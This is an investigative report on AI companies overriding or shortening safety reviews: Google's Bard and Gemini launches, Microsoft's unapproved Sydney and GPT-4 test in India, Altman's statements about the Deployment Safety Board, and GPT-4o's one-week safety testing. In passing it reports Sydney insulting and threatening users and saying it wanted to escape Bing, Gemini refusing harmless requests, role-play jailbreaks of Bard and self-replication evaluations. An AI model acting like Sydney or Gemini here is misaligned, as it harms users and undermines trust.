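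Gennai told Business Insider that she had "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and sent the result to a committee of senior product, research and business leaders. The committee decided it was appropriate to proceed with "a limited experimental launch". She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead. When Bloomberg reported that she had overruled the evaluation, she replied that the decision had not been hers alone.

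She acknowledges changing the document before the committee received it. She does not deny removing the recommendation, and her remark about the reviewers' role would explain why she did so. The accounts conflict over the risks, since she says she added some and the newspaper's sources say she made them look smaller. Both could be true if the edited document listed more risks in milder language. Only a comparison of the two versions would settle this.

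Removing a recommendation from a risk evaluation can change a decision even if every listed risk stays in. A committee that reads "The chatbot sometimes gives dangerous instructions" may assume that the reviewers considered this tolerable, since every new product has risks. If the next line is "We advise against launching", the committee learns that the reviewers thought the safeguards were inadequate. If that line is removed, the committee can approve the launch without knowing that it is rejecting anyone's advice.

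Wired reported in 2025 that managers had overruled attempts to delay Bard. Google replied that no team "that had a role in green-lighting or blocking a launch" had recommended against launching. But Gennai had said two years earlier that the reviewers were not meant to have such a role, so Google's statement could be literally true even if both reviewers had written that Bard should not be released.

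Bloomberg also reported that Google's AI ethics staff felt "disempowered and demoralized", and that managers had told them not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools. According to PhoneArena, staff who spoke up were reportedly told that they were just trying to slow the process down. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel told Bloomberg that the company was "continuing to invest in the teams" that applied its AI Principles, but he did not address the evaluation.

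### What counted as ready

Google's leaders were calling Bard an experiment before they released it. *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023) described a company-wide meeting on 2 March, the audio of which the broadcaster CNBC had obtained. An employee asked why Google saw search as the first big use for models that were not good at sticking to facts. Jack Krawczyk, the product lead for Bard, said that "Bard is not search" and called it an experiment and a creative companion, but added that Google could not stop people from trying to use it like search. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said it was important to acknowledge the product's limitations and promised that "when we launch, we'll make clear it's an experimental product". The recording is good evidence that both men knew about the accuracy problem before the launch.

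Gennai used the same label to defend the shorter review. According to Fox Business, she said her decision was sound because Bard was a preview product and demonstrations did not typically go through all the review steps. The outlet's source dismissed this explanation in crude terms. In effect, the committee could ask whether an experiment's remaining faults were tolerable in a limited trial, instead of whether the product was safe enough to release, as reviewers would for a finished product.

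A lower standard for experiments is reasonable if they are small or their participants know the risks. A drug company may give an unproven medicine to a hundred informed volunteers, but it may not sell that medicine to the public labelled "experimental". Bard fell between these two cases. Google told users that Bard might give inaccurate information, which Schoon counted in the company's favour. But Bard was open to the public, and someone who asked it about scuba diving faced the same danger whether Google called it a product or a preview. PhoneArena questioned whether Google was using the experimental label to limit its own risk, given that the company also planned AI features for Gmail, Docs and YouTube.

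Google also scored products for readiness and required them to reach a threshold before release. The threshold for child safety was 100 percent. Endicott reports that for "fairness", roughly the avoidance of bias against groups of people, Gennai said Google "might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". According to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"*, she had also said that some compromises might be necessary to launch sooner.

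Endicott does not explain how Google calculated the scores, so their meaning is unclear. A score of 85 percent could mean that a product answered 85 percent of test questions acceptably, which would allow 15 biased answers in every 100. It could also mean that a team had completed 85 percent of its planned precautions, in which case the product might show hardly any bias. The figures do show that Google held different harms to different standards. The Fox Business source described the same priorities more crudely, saying that managers no longer cared about fairness as long as the product did not create child abuse material or embarrass the company over a politician. But a lower fairness threshold cannot explain why Google released a chatbot that had given instructions that would crash a plane, because that is not a fairness problem. It is not known whether Bard needed a minimum score for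 dangerous advice, or what that score was.

### How far the accounts agree

Four news organisations have reported that Google's managers went ahead despite the reviewers' objections.

| Account | Who spoke | What happened to the objections |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times (via Business Insider) | Two people familiar with the process | Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks |
| Bloomberg (via Endicott) | 18 current and former employees for the whole article | Gennai overruled an evaluation that Bard was not ready |
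| Fox Business | One former high-level employee | Gennai edited the reviewers' responses and passed the product up to leadership |
| Wired (via Android Authority) | More than 50 current and former employees for the whole article | Managers overruled attempts to delay the launch |

The four reports may share witnesses. Probably only a handful of people saw the evaluation both before and after Gennai changed it. The two people who spoke to the Times could be among Bloomberg's 18, and one of the two could be the Fox Business source. That source spoke in 2024 and could have read the earlier articles by then. Google called the allegations "old claims" that reflected the view of one former employee and misrepresented how it launched its products.

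An anonymous source told Fox Business that some employees wanted to examine the data behind Bard because early results were "concerning", and that one suggested building a tool to find out what the model had learned from it. The source said managers refused, explaining that "we got to get to market because we are losing to ChatGPT". No other account supports this, so it depends on one person who was plainly angry with the company.

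Gennai's own statements are the most valuable evidence because she was named and had an interest in defending herself. They confirm that reviewers identified risks, that she changed their document, and that senior leaders then approved the launch. The report of a recommendation to block Bard comes from unnamed sources, but her remark about the reviewers' role makes it more credible. Only unnamed sources say that she played down the risks, and she disputes this. The employees' test comments count as internal documents.

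Whether the committee overruled the warning or accepted it with limits depends on its conditions, which were continued training of the model, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Further training might improve later versions but could not help people using Bard on the first day, and disclaimers do not fix the fault, so only the guardrails could have addressed it at launch. According to Fortune (2023), the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate reported in early April that users could easily get around Bard's protections against misinformation by asking it to play a role, such as someone trying to convince others of a conspiracy theory.

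The nonprofit's testers were trying to trick the chatbot, so their results do not show how it answered an honest question about diving. The dangerous answers that employees reported came from versions before the launch, and Google may have fixed some of them. The evidence that Google overruled the warning is therefore strongest for false statements, which Google expected to continue and disclosed to users. Google probably also overruled the warning about dangerous instructions, but this is less certain.

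Competition clearly hurried the project. The 100-day target was a response to ChatGPT, and in February a Google employee working on AI told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly". Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, later testified in the US government's antitrust case that people could not conclude that Google had rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. She pointed out that Microsoft's presentation had also contained errors, and said that Google had hesitated to put forward such an immature technology. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* disputes her account, noting that Microsoft had sent invitations to its event four days before Google announced Bard. Pichai had given employees another reason for the timing, saying that outside testers were about to get Bard and the news might leak.

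Reid's testimony was sworn, but it concerns the February announcement. The only direct evidence of motive for the committee's decision in March is the remark about losing to ChatGPT, which one anonymous source attributed to unnamed managers.

### The review group after Bard

Bard's developers worked even faster after the launch. The Information reported that lawyers could review a new feature within a day, and that the team now prepared in a week what might once have taken a quarter. The pace startled some employees and invigorated others. A one-day review may be enough for a small feature, so the speed does not prove that anyone missed a problem.

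Google says it more than doubled its AI Principles reviews in 2023, to over 500, or about two every working day. It also says it reviews all generative AI projects, a stricter rule than the one Digital Watch describes for most teams. Testing led Google to limit how Bard could refer to itself, so that users would not mistake it for a person.

In early 2024 Gennai, the founder of the Responsible Innovation group, left suddenly, and Google transferred 90 percent of the team to trust and safety, a department in its global affairs division. Google said the work would continue and that the change put it at the centre of the company's trust and safety efforts. Employees questioned whether the company could still keep its commitments, according to Digital Watch. The Fox Business source claimed that the risk assessment itself had changed, from asking how a model might affect users to asking what risk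 it posed to Google's business. That would be more serious than the reorganisation, but the claim has a single anonymous source. Google's latest progress report describes several layers of oversight, with automated attack tests and expert review, according to Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development*.

### Gemini's pictures and AI Overviews

In February 2024 Google's chatbot, by then called Gemini, drew racially diverse Nazis and showed people of colour when users asked for a US senator from the 1800s. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. Here too, employees had reportedly raised concerns before the launch, after finding that the word "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people in an uncensored version of the image generator. A former employee told Wired that they had asked for more time to fix such problems and urged the product team to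 block pictures of people altogether.

Google did not block pictures of people, and the failure that followed was almost the reverse of the one the testers had found. The company had adjusted the model to show a range of people, and it later admitted that this adjustment "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". It also said the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests. The testers' complaint about stereotypes may well have prompted the adjustment, in which case the team did not ignore it. But if the former employee's account is right, Google overruled the testers' broader request to block pictures of people. Blocking these pictures would have prevented the embarrassment, and Google did so only after the public had complained.

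Google's 2023 progress update describes an internal discussion about realistic pictures of people, which weighed the danger of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits to small businesses and creators. Google chose to offer the technology with strict testing and filters. The passage is about such pictures in general, so it is not evidence of what anyone said about Gemini.

Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, goes further and reports that the Gemini team knew about the excessive diversity before launch because someone had warned it. He cites anonymous people close to the project, who said that one language model rewrote each request before passing it to an image generator, so "an auto mechanic" might become an Asian mechanic or an African American woman. This description fits the pictures that users got. But Solana's claim is weaker evidence than the former employee's account in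 Wired, because his article is a polemic against Google's diversity policies and he does not say who gave the warning or whether it reached an executive.

A test version of AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google added to its search results in May 2024, drew public criticism. Tom's Hardware's *Google's AI Bots Tout 'Benefits' of Genocide, Slavery, Fascism, Other Evils* reported that the test version listed economic advantages when asked whether slavery had been beneficial. The drawbacks it gave included the inefficiency of slave labour but not human suffering. The complaint was specific, but it came from a journalist rather than from Google's staff, testers or business partners. Android Authority's summary of the Wired investigation mentions the later trouble with AI Overviews but describes no internal warning. On this evidence, AI Overviews does not count as a case of an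 overridden warning.

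## Bing Chat, GPT-4 and the board that was meant to approve releases

Google's reviewers could only advise. OpenAI and Microsoft had a stricter arrangement on paper, under which neither company could release a sufficiently powerful model without approval from their joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). The DSB was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which governed the nonprofit and could fire its chief executive. Some of the directors later complained about what Sam Altman had told them, or not told them, about the DSB's work.

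### What needed the DSB's approval

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019, supplying the supercomputers that train OpenAI's models and building the models into its own products. In a submission for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the two companies had established the Deployment Safety Board's (DSB) procedures in 2021, before any law required such a review. They agreed on capability thresholds, and the DSB had to review any model that reached one before it was first released or used in a product. Staff at both companies documented for the DSB how they had identified, measured and tried to reduce risks.

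OpenAI (2023) stated more directly in its own paper for the summit that the DSB "approves decisions by either party" to deploy a model above the threshold, but has no say over whether a company may train one. Microsoft therefore needed the DSB's approval to put GPT-4 into its search engine, just as OpenAI needed it to put GPT-4 into ChatGPT. Microsoft also carried out its own review of the finished product to check whether the filters and other safeguards worked.

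According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify for the DSB's review. The original ChatGPT ran on an older model, so it was presumably below the threshold. If so, OpenAI would not have broken this particular rule by rushing its release.

Neither company's paper names the DSB's members, gives the threshold or explains what happened when the two companies disagreed. In August 2024, US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman to ask what the threshold was and how the DSB reached decisions, and requested a chart showing who could veto a release and when someone could overrule the veto. If each company's representatives could block the other's launches, the DSB gave both companies an outside check on rushed releases. That check was much weaker if a product team could decide for itself that its model fell below the threshold, or that a small trial did not count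 as a deployment.

### The test in India

People in India used the chatbot that became Bing Chat, code-named Sydney, well before Americans did. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT appeared, Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after she compared it to a robot called Sofia. By her account, when she said she might report it, it told her that no one would listen to or believe her, and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted that they resembled what users of the new Bing encountered three months later.

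Another user wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely", according to Semafor. The customer service representative on the forum seemed not to know what the complaints were about, and asked whether they had to do with Bing.

In February 2023, after the new Bing began insulting people in the United States, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team seemed to have missed some complaints in its analysis.

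A team could make this mistake sincerely. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 turns hostile, and staff read 500 chosen at random. The chance that all 500 are harmless is 0.9999^500, or about 95 percent, so the team will probably conclude that the problem doesn't exist. If a public launch then brings a million conversations, about 100 will turn hostile, and some of those users will post screenshots. A complaint like Gupta's is valuable because the user has already found a rare case that a random sample would probably miss.

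There is no evidence that anyone with the power to change or stop Sydney saw the forum posts before the launch, so Microsoft missed this warning rather than overruling it. That is still awkward for Microsoft, because it defended early release on the grounds that real use reveals faults, yet did not notice a fault that real use had revealed.

It is less clear which model these users were talking to. Microsoft said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old code name for "a chat feature based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. It did not specify in that statement which model was running two years later.

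Several later reports say that in 2022 Microsoft also tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the DSB had approved it. Warren and Trahan, relying on the New York Times, wrote that Microsoft first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee came forward and the press asked questions. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz covered the episode again in a New Yorker investigation in April 2026. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said "It just was kind of completely ignored", apparently meaning the required review. The New Yorker calls the product an early version of ChatGPT, while the other accounts refer to GPT-4.

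The evidence supports two separate failures. Gupta's complaint and the unapproved test come from the same country and the same year, but nobody has shown that she was talking to GPT-4. Without that link, the evidence doesn't show that Microsoft secretly released GPT-4, received complaints about it from users and launched it anyway.

Skipping the DSB clearly bypassed a review, and Microsoft's reported admission is fairly strong evidence that this happened. Microsoft may also have overruled a warning. According to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation by the Indian outlet Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. This is weaker evidence than the admission because the summary doesn't include who gave the advice or what danger they had in mind.

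The missing approval matters even though a limited trial of a chatbot in a search engine was unlikely to cause a disaster. The companies did not know how harmless the model was, which was the reason for having a review. GPT-4 was also the first model the rule applied to, and Microsoft did not follow it. If a company can skip the review whenever it considers a trial minor, the DSB may not see the releases that most need a second opinion.

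Microsoft ran the test, and the complaint against Altman is that he did not tell OpenAI's board about it. The New Yorker reported that as Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, was leaving a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. A book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, makes the same claim, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract. The two accounts may well depend on the same insiders. If the accounts are right, the directors did not know that anything had gone wrong, so they could not ask Microsoft for an explanation or OpenAI's managers for a stricter procedure.

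### The launch of the new Bing

Microsoft did a good deal of testing before it presented the new Bing in February 2023. Its submission to the British government describes extensive red teaming of the underlying model with OpenAI, followed by many rounds on the Bing application itself. Some testers attacked it, while others used it as ordinary customers might, to look for problems that arise without malice. Microsoft also developed new measures of how often the chatbot produced harmful content or made claims its sources did not support, and how often attempts to get around its rules succeeded.

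Microsoft built several safeguards into Bing. The chatbot linked to the websites behind its answers so that users could check them, filters could block harmful text, and hidden instructions guided its behaviour. Microsoft also began with a limited preview. Nobody has claimed that Microsoft skipped its own product review. Neither company's paper gives the date when the DSB approved GPT-4, so the papers do not establish that the approval came before the February preview.

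OpenAI had nevertheless urged Microsoft to slow down, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to an Ars Technica article about the report, copied on the website of Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, HKCERT, OpenAI warned Microsoft of "the perils of rushing to integrate" its technology without more training. One of its main worries was that the chatbot might give inaccurate or unhinged answers.

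The chatbot did give unhinged answers. Within days of the launch, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it was in love with him, and that he was not happily married. Other users got the same belligerent replies that Gupta had described in November.

Microsoft responded by limiting the number of exchanges a user could have with Bing. Jordi Ribas, who ran search, said very long chats could confuse the model and lead to answers that were less accurate or "in a tone that we did not intend". When users asked Bing about Sydney or its feelings, it now said it preferred not to continue the conversation.

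On the available evidence, Microsoft at least partly accepted OpenAI's warning about accuracy and launched with limits, but it overruled the warning about unhinged behaviour. The links to websites partly addressed the concern about inaccuracy, and the limited preview exposed fewer people to any fault. Neither would prevent a long conversation from going wrong. The cap on conversation length would have, and Microsoft could have set it on the first day. This conclusion assumes that OpenAI's message reached someone at Microsoft who could have delayed the launch, and the Journal's report, as Ars Technica retells it, does not identify the recipient.

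Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like these "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This seems doubtful for long conversations, since testers can hold them in a lab and a user in India had already described the result. Scott may have meant that testers could not have predicted every strange thing the chatbot would say, which is a better argument, but the cap on conversation length works without such predictions.

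Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, disputed that the company had been careless. He told Wired that it had put a lot of effort into "a safety harness" before releasing Sydney with GPT-4, and that some of the remaining work could happen only in real use. A Microsoft spokesperson gave Ars Technica a similar defence and said the company was ready to fix unexpected problems quickly.

OpenAI's advice to slow down was right, but Microsoft's managers might have discounted it because ChatGPT competed with Bing for attention and OpenAI stood to gain from a delay. The advice might have been especially easy to discount because OpenAI had just released ChatGPT after two weeks of hurried preparation.

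Competition probably contributed to Microsoft's hurry, and some of it came from OpenAI. The Journal's sources said Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing of ChatGPT's launch, which came while Microsoft was still working on Bing. Some employees feared that ChatGPT was drawing attention away from Bing. Others thought the delay might be useful, because Microsoft could learn from ChatGPT's mistakes before releasing its own product. These accounts describe how people at Microsoft felt, but they don't report a decision to ignore OpenAI's advice because of ChatGPT. The spokesperson gave a reason unrelated to rivals, saying that half of all ordinary web searches fail to give people an answer.

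By June 2023, according to the Journal, the new Bing had not come close to ChatGPT's success, though an executive deciding in January could not have known this.

Semafor's reporter Louise was more critical of Microsoft's secrecy than of the chatbot's faults. She thought Microsoft should have told the public that it had tested the chatbot in India and what it had learned there, though she did not think a company had to withdraw a chatbot every time it misbehaved. Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant quoted in her article, considered it "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect companies to make large financial sacrifices that no law requires.

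### Three enhancements and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the DSB had approved only one of them. This account also comes from Hagey's book, which draws on insiders.

The summary does not describe the enhancements or state whether OpenAI released the two that lacked approval, so it does not establish that anyone bypassed a review. The DSB might have rejected the two enhancements, or it might not have finished reviewing them. Altman could have known that they lacked approval, or he could have mistaken a favourable discussion for a decision. Some of these possibilities would reflect much worse on him than others.

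If Hagey's account is accurate, the incident shows how much the directors depended on the person they were supposed to supervise. They did not sit on the review, and a director who hears that the safety body has approved all three enhancements has no obvious reason to ask for the files. The directors had already learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and after Toner's discovery they could no longer take such a statement on trust.

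The evidence for the number of approvals is weaker than the evidence for the India test, which Microsoft reportedly admitted. The number of approvals depends on an account of what Altman said in a meeting and what Toner found out afterwards. The DSB's records would settle at least whether Toner's finding was correct, but neither company has published them.

### Murati and GPT-4 Turbo

The best-sourced dispute over the DSB came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2026 the jury watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer and, for a few days in November 2023, its interim chief executive. She said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No." TechYes' *Openai musk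 v altman mira murati* (2026), a repost of The Verge's report, adds that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel.

Murati says she then sent the model through the DSB anyway, AI Directory reports. On her account, Altman wrongly told her that she could skip the review, but she checked and the review took place, so any attempt to bypass it failed. Headlines about her testimony can obscure this by leaving the impression that OpenAI released a model without a safety review.

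The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, since Musk's lawyers accused Altman of giving a false assurance about a review of that model. The DSB's rule depended on capability, and someone could sincerely argue that a revised version of an approved model did not need a new approval. Others could reply that revisions change how a model behaves, sometimes in ways the developer did not intend. OpenAI might have asked a lawyer to settle the question, so Altman's statement was plausible enough to be believed if Murati had not checked it.

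Murati's testimony is stronger evidence that Altman's statement was wrong than that he knew it was wrong. He might have misunderstood a lawyer or repeated something he had heard from a colleague. Murati also complained more broadly that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times, and described him as deceptive at times. That makes an innocent misunderstanding seem less likely to her, but a jury or a reader has to judge without her first-hand knowledge.

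Murati also limited her criticism of Altman, calling it "completely management related" and saying that she had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her in a difficult job. After the directors fired him, she pressed them for a fuller justification and wanted him to remain chief executive, because she feared that the company would fall apart. She has since founded an AI company that competes with OpenAI, which gives her a possible motive to damage Altman. But a witness with that aim would hardly have volunteered that her complaint was about management, and her restraint makes the specific claim about the DSB more believable.

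Nothing in the reported testimony connects Altman's statement with a rival's launch.

### What the trial decided

Musk's case was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, but his lawyers used the company's handling of safety, along with testimony from former insiders, to argue that it had abandoned its mission. Toner said in video testimony that the directors had fired Altman over "a pattern of behavior" and for "no one single cause". The pattern concerned his honesty and resistance to oversight, as Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

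Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on how nonprofits are run. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission.

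An expert witness of this kind gives an opinion on what follows if certain facts are true, without investigating whether they are, and Schizer did not claim to have investigated them. The first half of the assumption contradicts Murati, who said the model did go through the DSB. His opinion on the second half still has some force, since a chief executive who gives a false assurance about a review has done something wrong whether or not a colleague catches it. Schizer said he had charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that he had no knowledge of AI technology, and Schizer replied that he did not need any to judge a board's responsibilities.

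Altman denied trying to deceive the directors. He testified that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" that had led to his dismissal. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he also said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confronted him with former colleagues' accusations of dishonesty, Altman disputed how Molo had described them and asked to see the testimony. He did acknowledge that trust between him and the directors had broken down.

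OpenAI's most direct answer on safety came from Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who joined its board in August 2024. Kolter testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on it, according to KTVU. He chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI made an independent oversight committee of the board in September 2024 (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). A director in that position should hear about a skipped review sooner than Toner and McCauley did. But Kolter joined after the events in dispute, so he cannot say from experience what happened in India in 2022 or between Altman and Murati.

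The defence also tried to show that Musk was no more cautious than the people he was suing. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, recalled a staff meeting in February 2018 where Musk announced his departure. Musk wanted to build artificial general intelligence quickly because he feared what would happen if someone else built it first. Achiam told him in front of the staff that this was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy in recognition. Under cross-examination, Achiam said his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million, so he too had something to lose. His account still shows that the argument for racing to build the technology before others do was already causing conflict at OpenAI nearly five years before ChatGPT.

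On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found for OpenAI because Musk had waited too long to sue. The law gave him two or three years, depending on the claim. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. The claim that Microsoft had aided OpenAI failed too, because it depended on the others. Musk said he would appeal.

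The verdict concerned a deadline, so it did not settle the safety allegations against OpenAI. The jury did not have to decide whether Altman misled Murati, how many enhancements the DSB had approved, or whether Microsoft had broken the rules in India. A verdict for Musk would also have left these questions open, because he could have won his claims for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment without proving that OpenAI had released an unsafe product.

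## GPT-4o and the shortening of safety tests

OpenAI's rules for catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, are public, unlike the Deployment Safety Board's threshold, so outsiders can compare them with what the company did next. GPT-4o, a model that accepts text, sound and pictures and can answer aloud, was the first big test of these rules. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024, after its staff had squeezed the framework's tests into about a week.

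### What the framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. The framework covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and "model autonomy", which includes a model's ability to copy or improve itself without human help. Staff had to rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both without and with safeguards. OpenAI promised to release a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or lower.

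In biology, a model rates as medium if it helps experts make a known weapon, and as high if it gives similar help to someone who has taken an introductory college course. The thresholds for persuasion are much vaguer. A medium model is about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and a high one matches "a country-wide change agent". OpenAI called its thresholds speculative.

The framework required testers to look for the worst case they knew of. They had to try prompts written for the purpose and also fine-tune, or retrain, copies of the model for a particular misuse, because a determined attacker might do the same. The framework promised independent audits but let OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, leadership and board decide how often to hold them. It also called for yearly safety drills, which could include practice at resisting "the pressures of our business or our culture".

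The framework set no minimum length for the tests, so a team could finish them in a week without breaking a written rule. The argument over GPT-4o is therefore about whether a week was enough.

### What the tests involve

OpenAI described its tests in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which came out almost three months after the launch. For biology, it randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with the help of the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse dangerous requests. For hacking, it gave the model 172 competition puzzles and ten attempts at each. The model solved 19 percent of the high-school puzzles, none of the college ones and 1 percent of the professional ones. It also failed all 100 trials on tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources.

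Computers can run many such trials at once, so a team with enough machines may lose little by having fewer days. If the team has to cut the number of trials, it loses certainty. A model that succeeds with probability q fails n times in a row with probability

(1 − q)^n.

For q = 0.03 and n = 100, this is about 0.05. So after 100 failures, a tester can be fairly confident that the true success rate is below 3 percent, assuming the trials are alike. After 20 failures, the tester can be equally confident only that the rate is below 14 percent, and a 14 percent success rate is enough for an attacker who can run the program again.

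Studies with human participants are harder to speed up. To measure how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races, then asked for their opinions again a week later to see whether the effect had lasted. A study like that can't be finished in a week, however many people work on it. (OpenAI released the voice features later than the text model, so it had more time for this one.)

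Some faults also take a long time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reposts the newspaper's April 2025 article. After testers find a fault, engineers have to change the model or its filters, and testers have to check that the repair worked and broke nothing else. If they find the fault on the last day before a fixed launch date, the company has to release the model with the fault, release something else, or miss the date.

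### One week for GPT-4o

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Its sources were three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party celebrating the product. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process."

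A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the evaluations were done in a single week. He said this was enough time but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". He said the team told itself afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said the company would allow more time in future.

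The critics and the team's own representative gave the same figure for the length of the tests, so it is well established. They disagree about whether the hurry did any damage.

The representative had a reasonable defence. He realised in April that time would be short and agreed a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

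The fallback plan makes the party look less damning, because OpenAI expected to have something to launch whatever the tests showed. But the plan would have helped only if the testers noticed a problem in time. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to analyse the results, so the rush affected the people judging the evidence as well as those gathering it.

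According to the Post, employees complained about the schedule but expected the model to pass. None of the three sources described a particular danger that OpenAI's leaders knew about and ignored. On this account, OpenAI shortened the safety review but did not override a warning.

Fortune's October 2024 account is harsher. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. One source said they pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. Nine days and one week are close enough to describe the same episode. The more important difference is whether the tests were finished. The representative quoted by the Post said a week was sufficient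 to complete them, while Fortune reported that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified them by launch day and relied on a preliminary finding that the model was safe.

Fortune's source also said that after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o might rate "high" for persuasion, which would have barred its release without further safeguards. OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests, and pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. Safe use by most people is weak evidence that a propagandist couldn't misuse it.

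OpenAI officially rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as borderline medium. In its published results, the model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than human writing overall, though they beat it in three of twelve comparisons. Because that result was so close to the boundary between low and medium, a later result of "high" could well have been a mistake in the method. But a longer review would have let staff debate this before the release. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it listed only three categories of catastrophic risk, and persuasion was no longer one of them.

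Outside testing was less rushed. More than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June. They concentrated on the risks of speech, such as the model imitating a user's voice, which it occasionally did by accident. OpenAI held back some audio and video features at the launch to continue this work. It came closer to its own ideal of a staged release with those features, so the complaint about haste applies mainly to the text and image model released in May.

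### Whether Google set the date

Google had scheduled its developer conference, Google I/O, for 14 May 2024. According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI knew that Google would present new AI features there and tease a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's, so OpenAI scheduled its own event for the day before. OpenAI denied this and said that only its internal safety and readiness processes determined its release dates.

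The denial is hard to reconcile with the rest of Fortune's account. A company that based its launch dates only on readiness would presumably have given its safety teams a few more days when they asked. An announcement meant to upstage a rival loses most of its value if it comes a day late, which would explain why Murati could not move this date when she had moved others. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but its reporters said several had confirmed parts of the timeline that the Wall Street Journal had published earlier.

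Even if OpenAI chose 13 May because of Google, it may not have moved the launch forward, because it may never have planned another date. Neither Fortune nor the Post reports another planned date, and the Post's article does not mention Google's conference. The preparedness representative's conversation with Murati in April also suggests that the team had known the approximate date for some weeks. The testers lost a week to the rivalry if OpenAI would otherwise have launched on 20 May, and months if it would otherwise have waited until the autumn.

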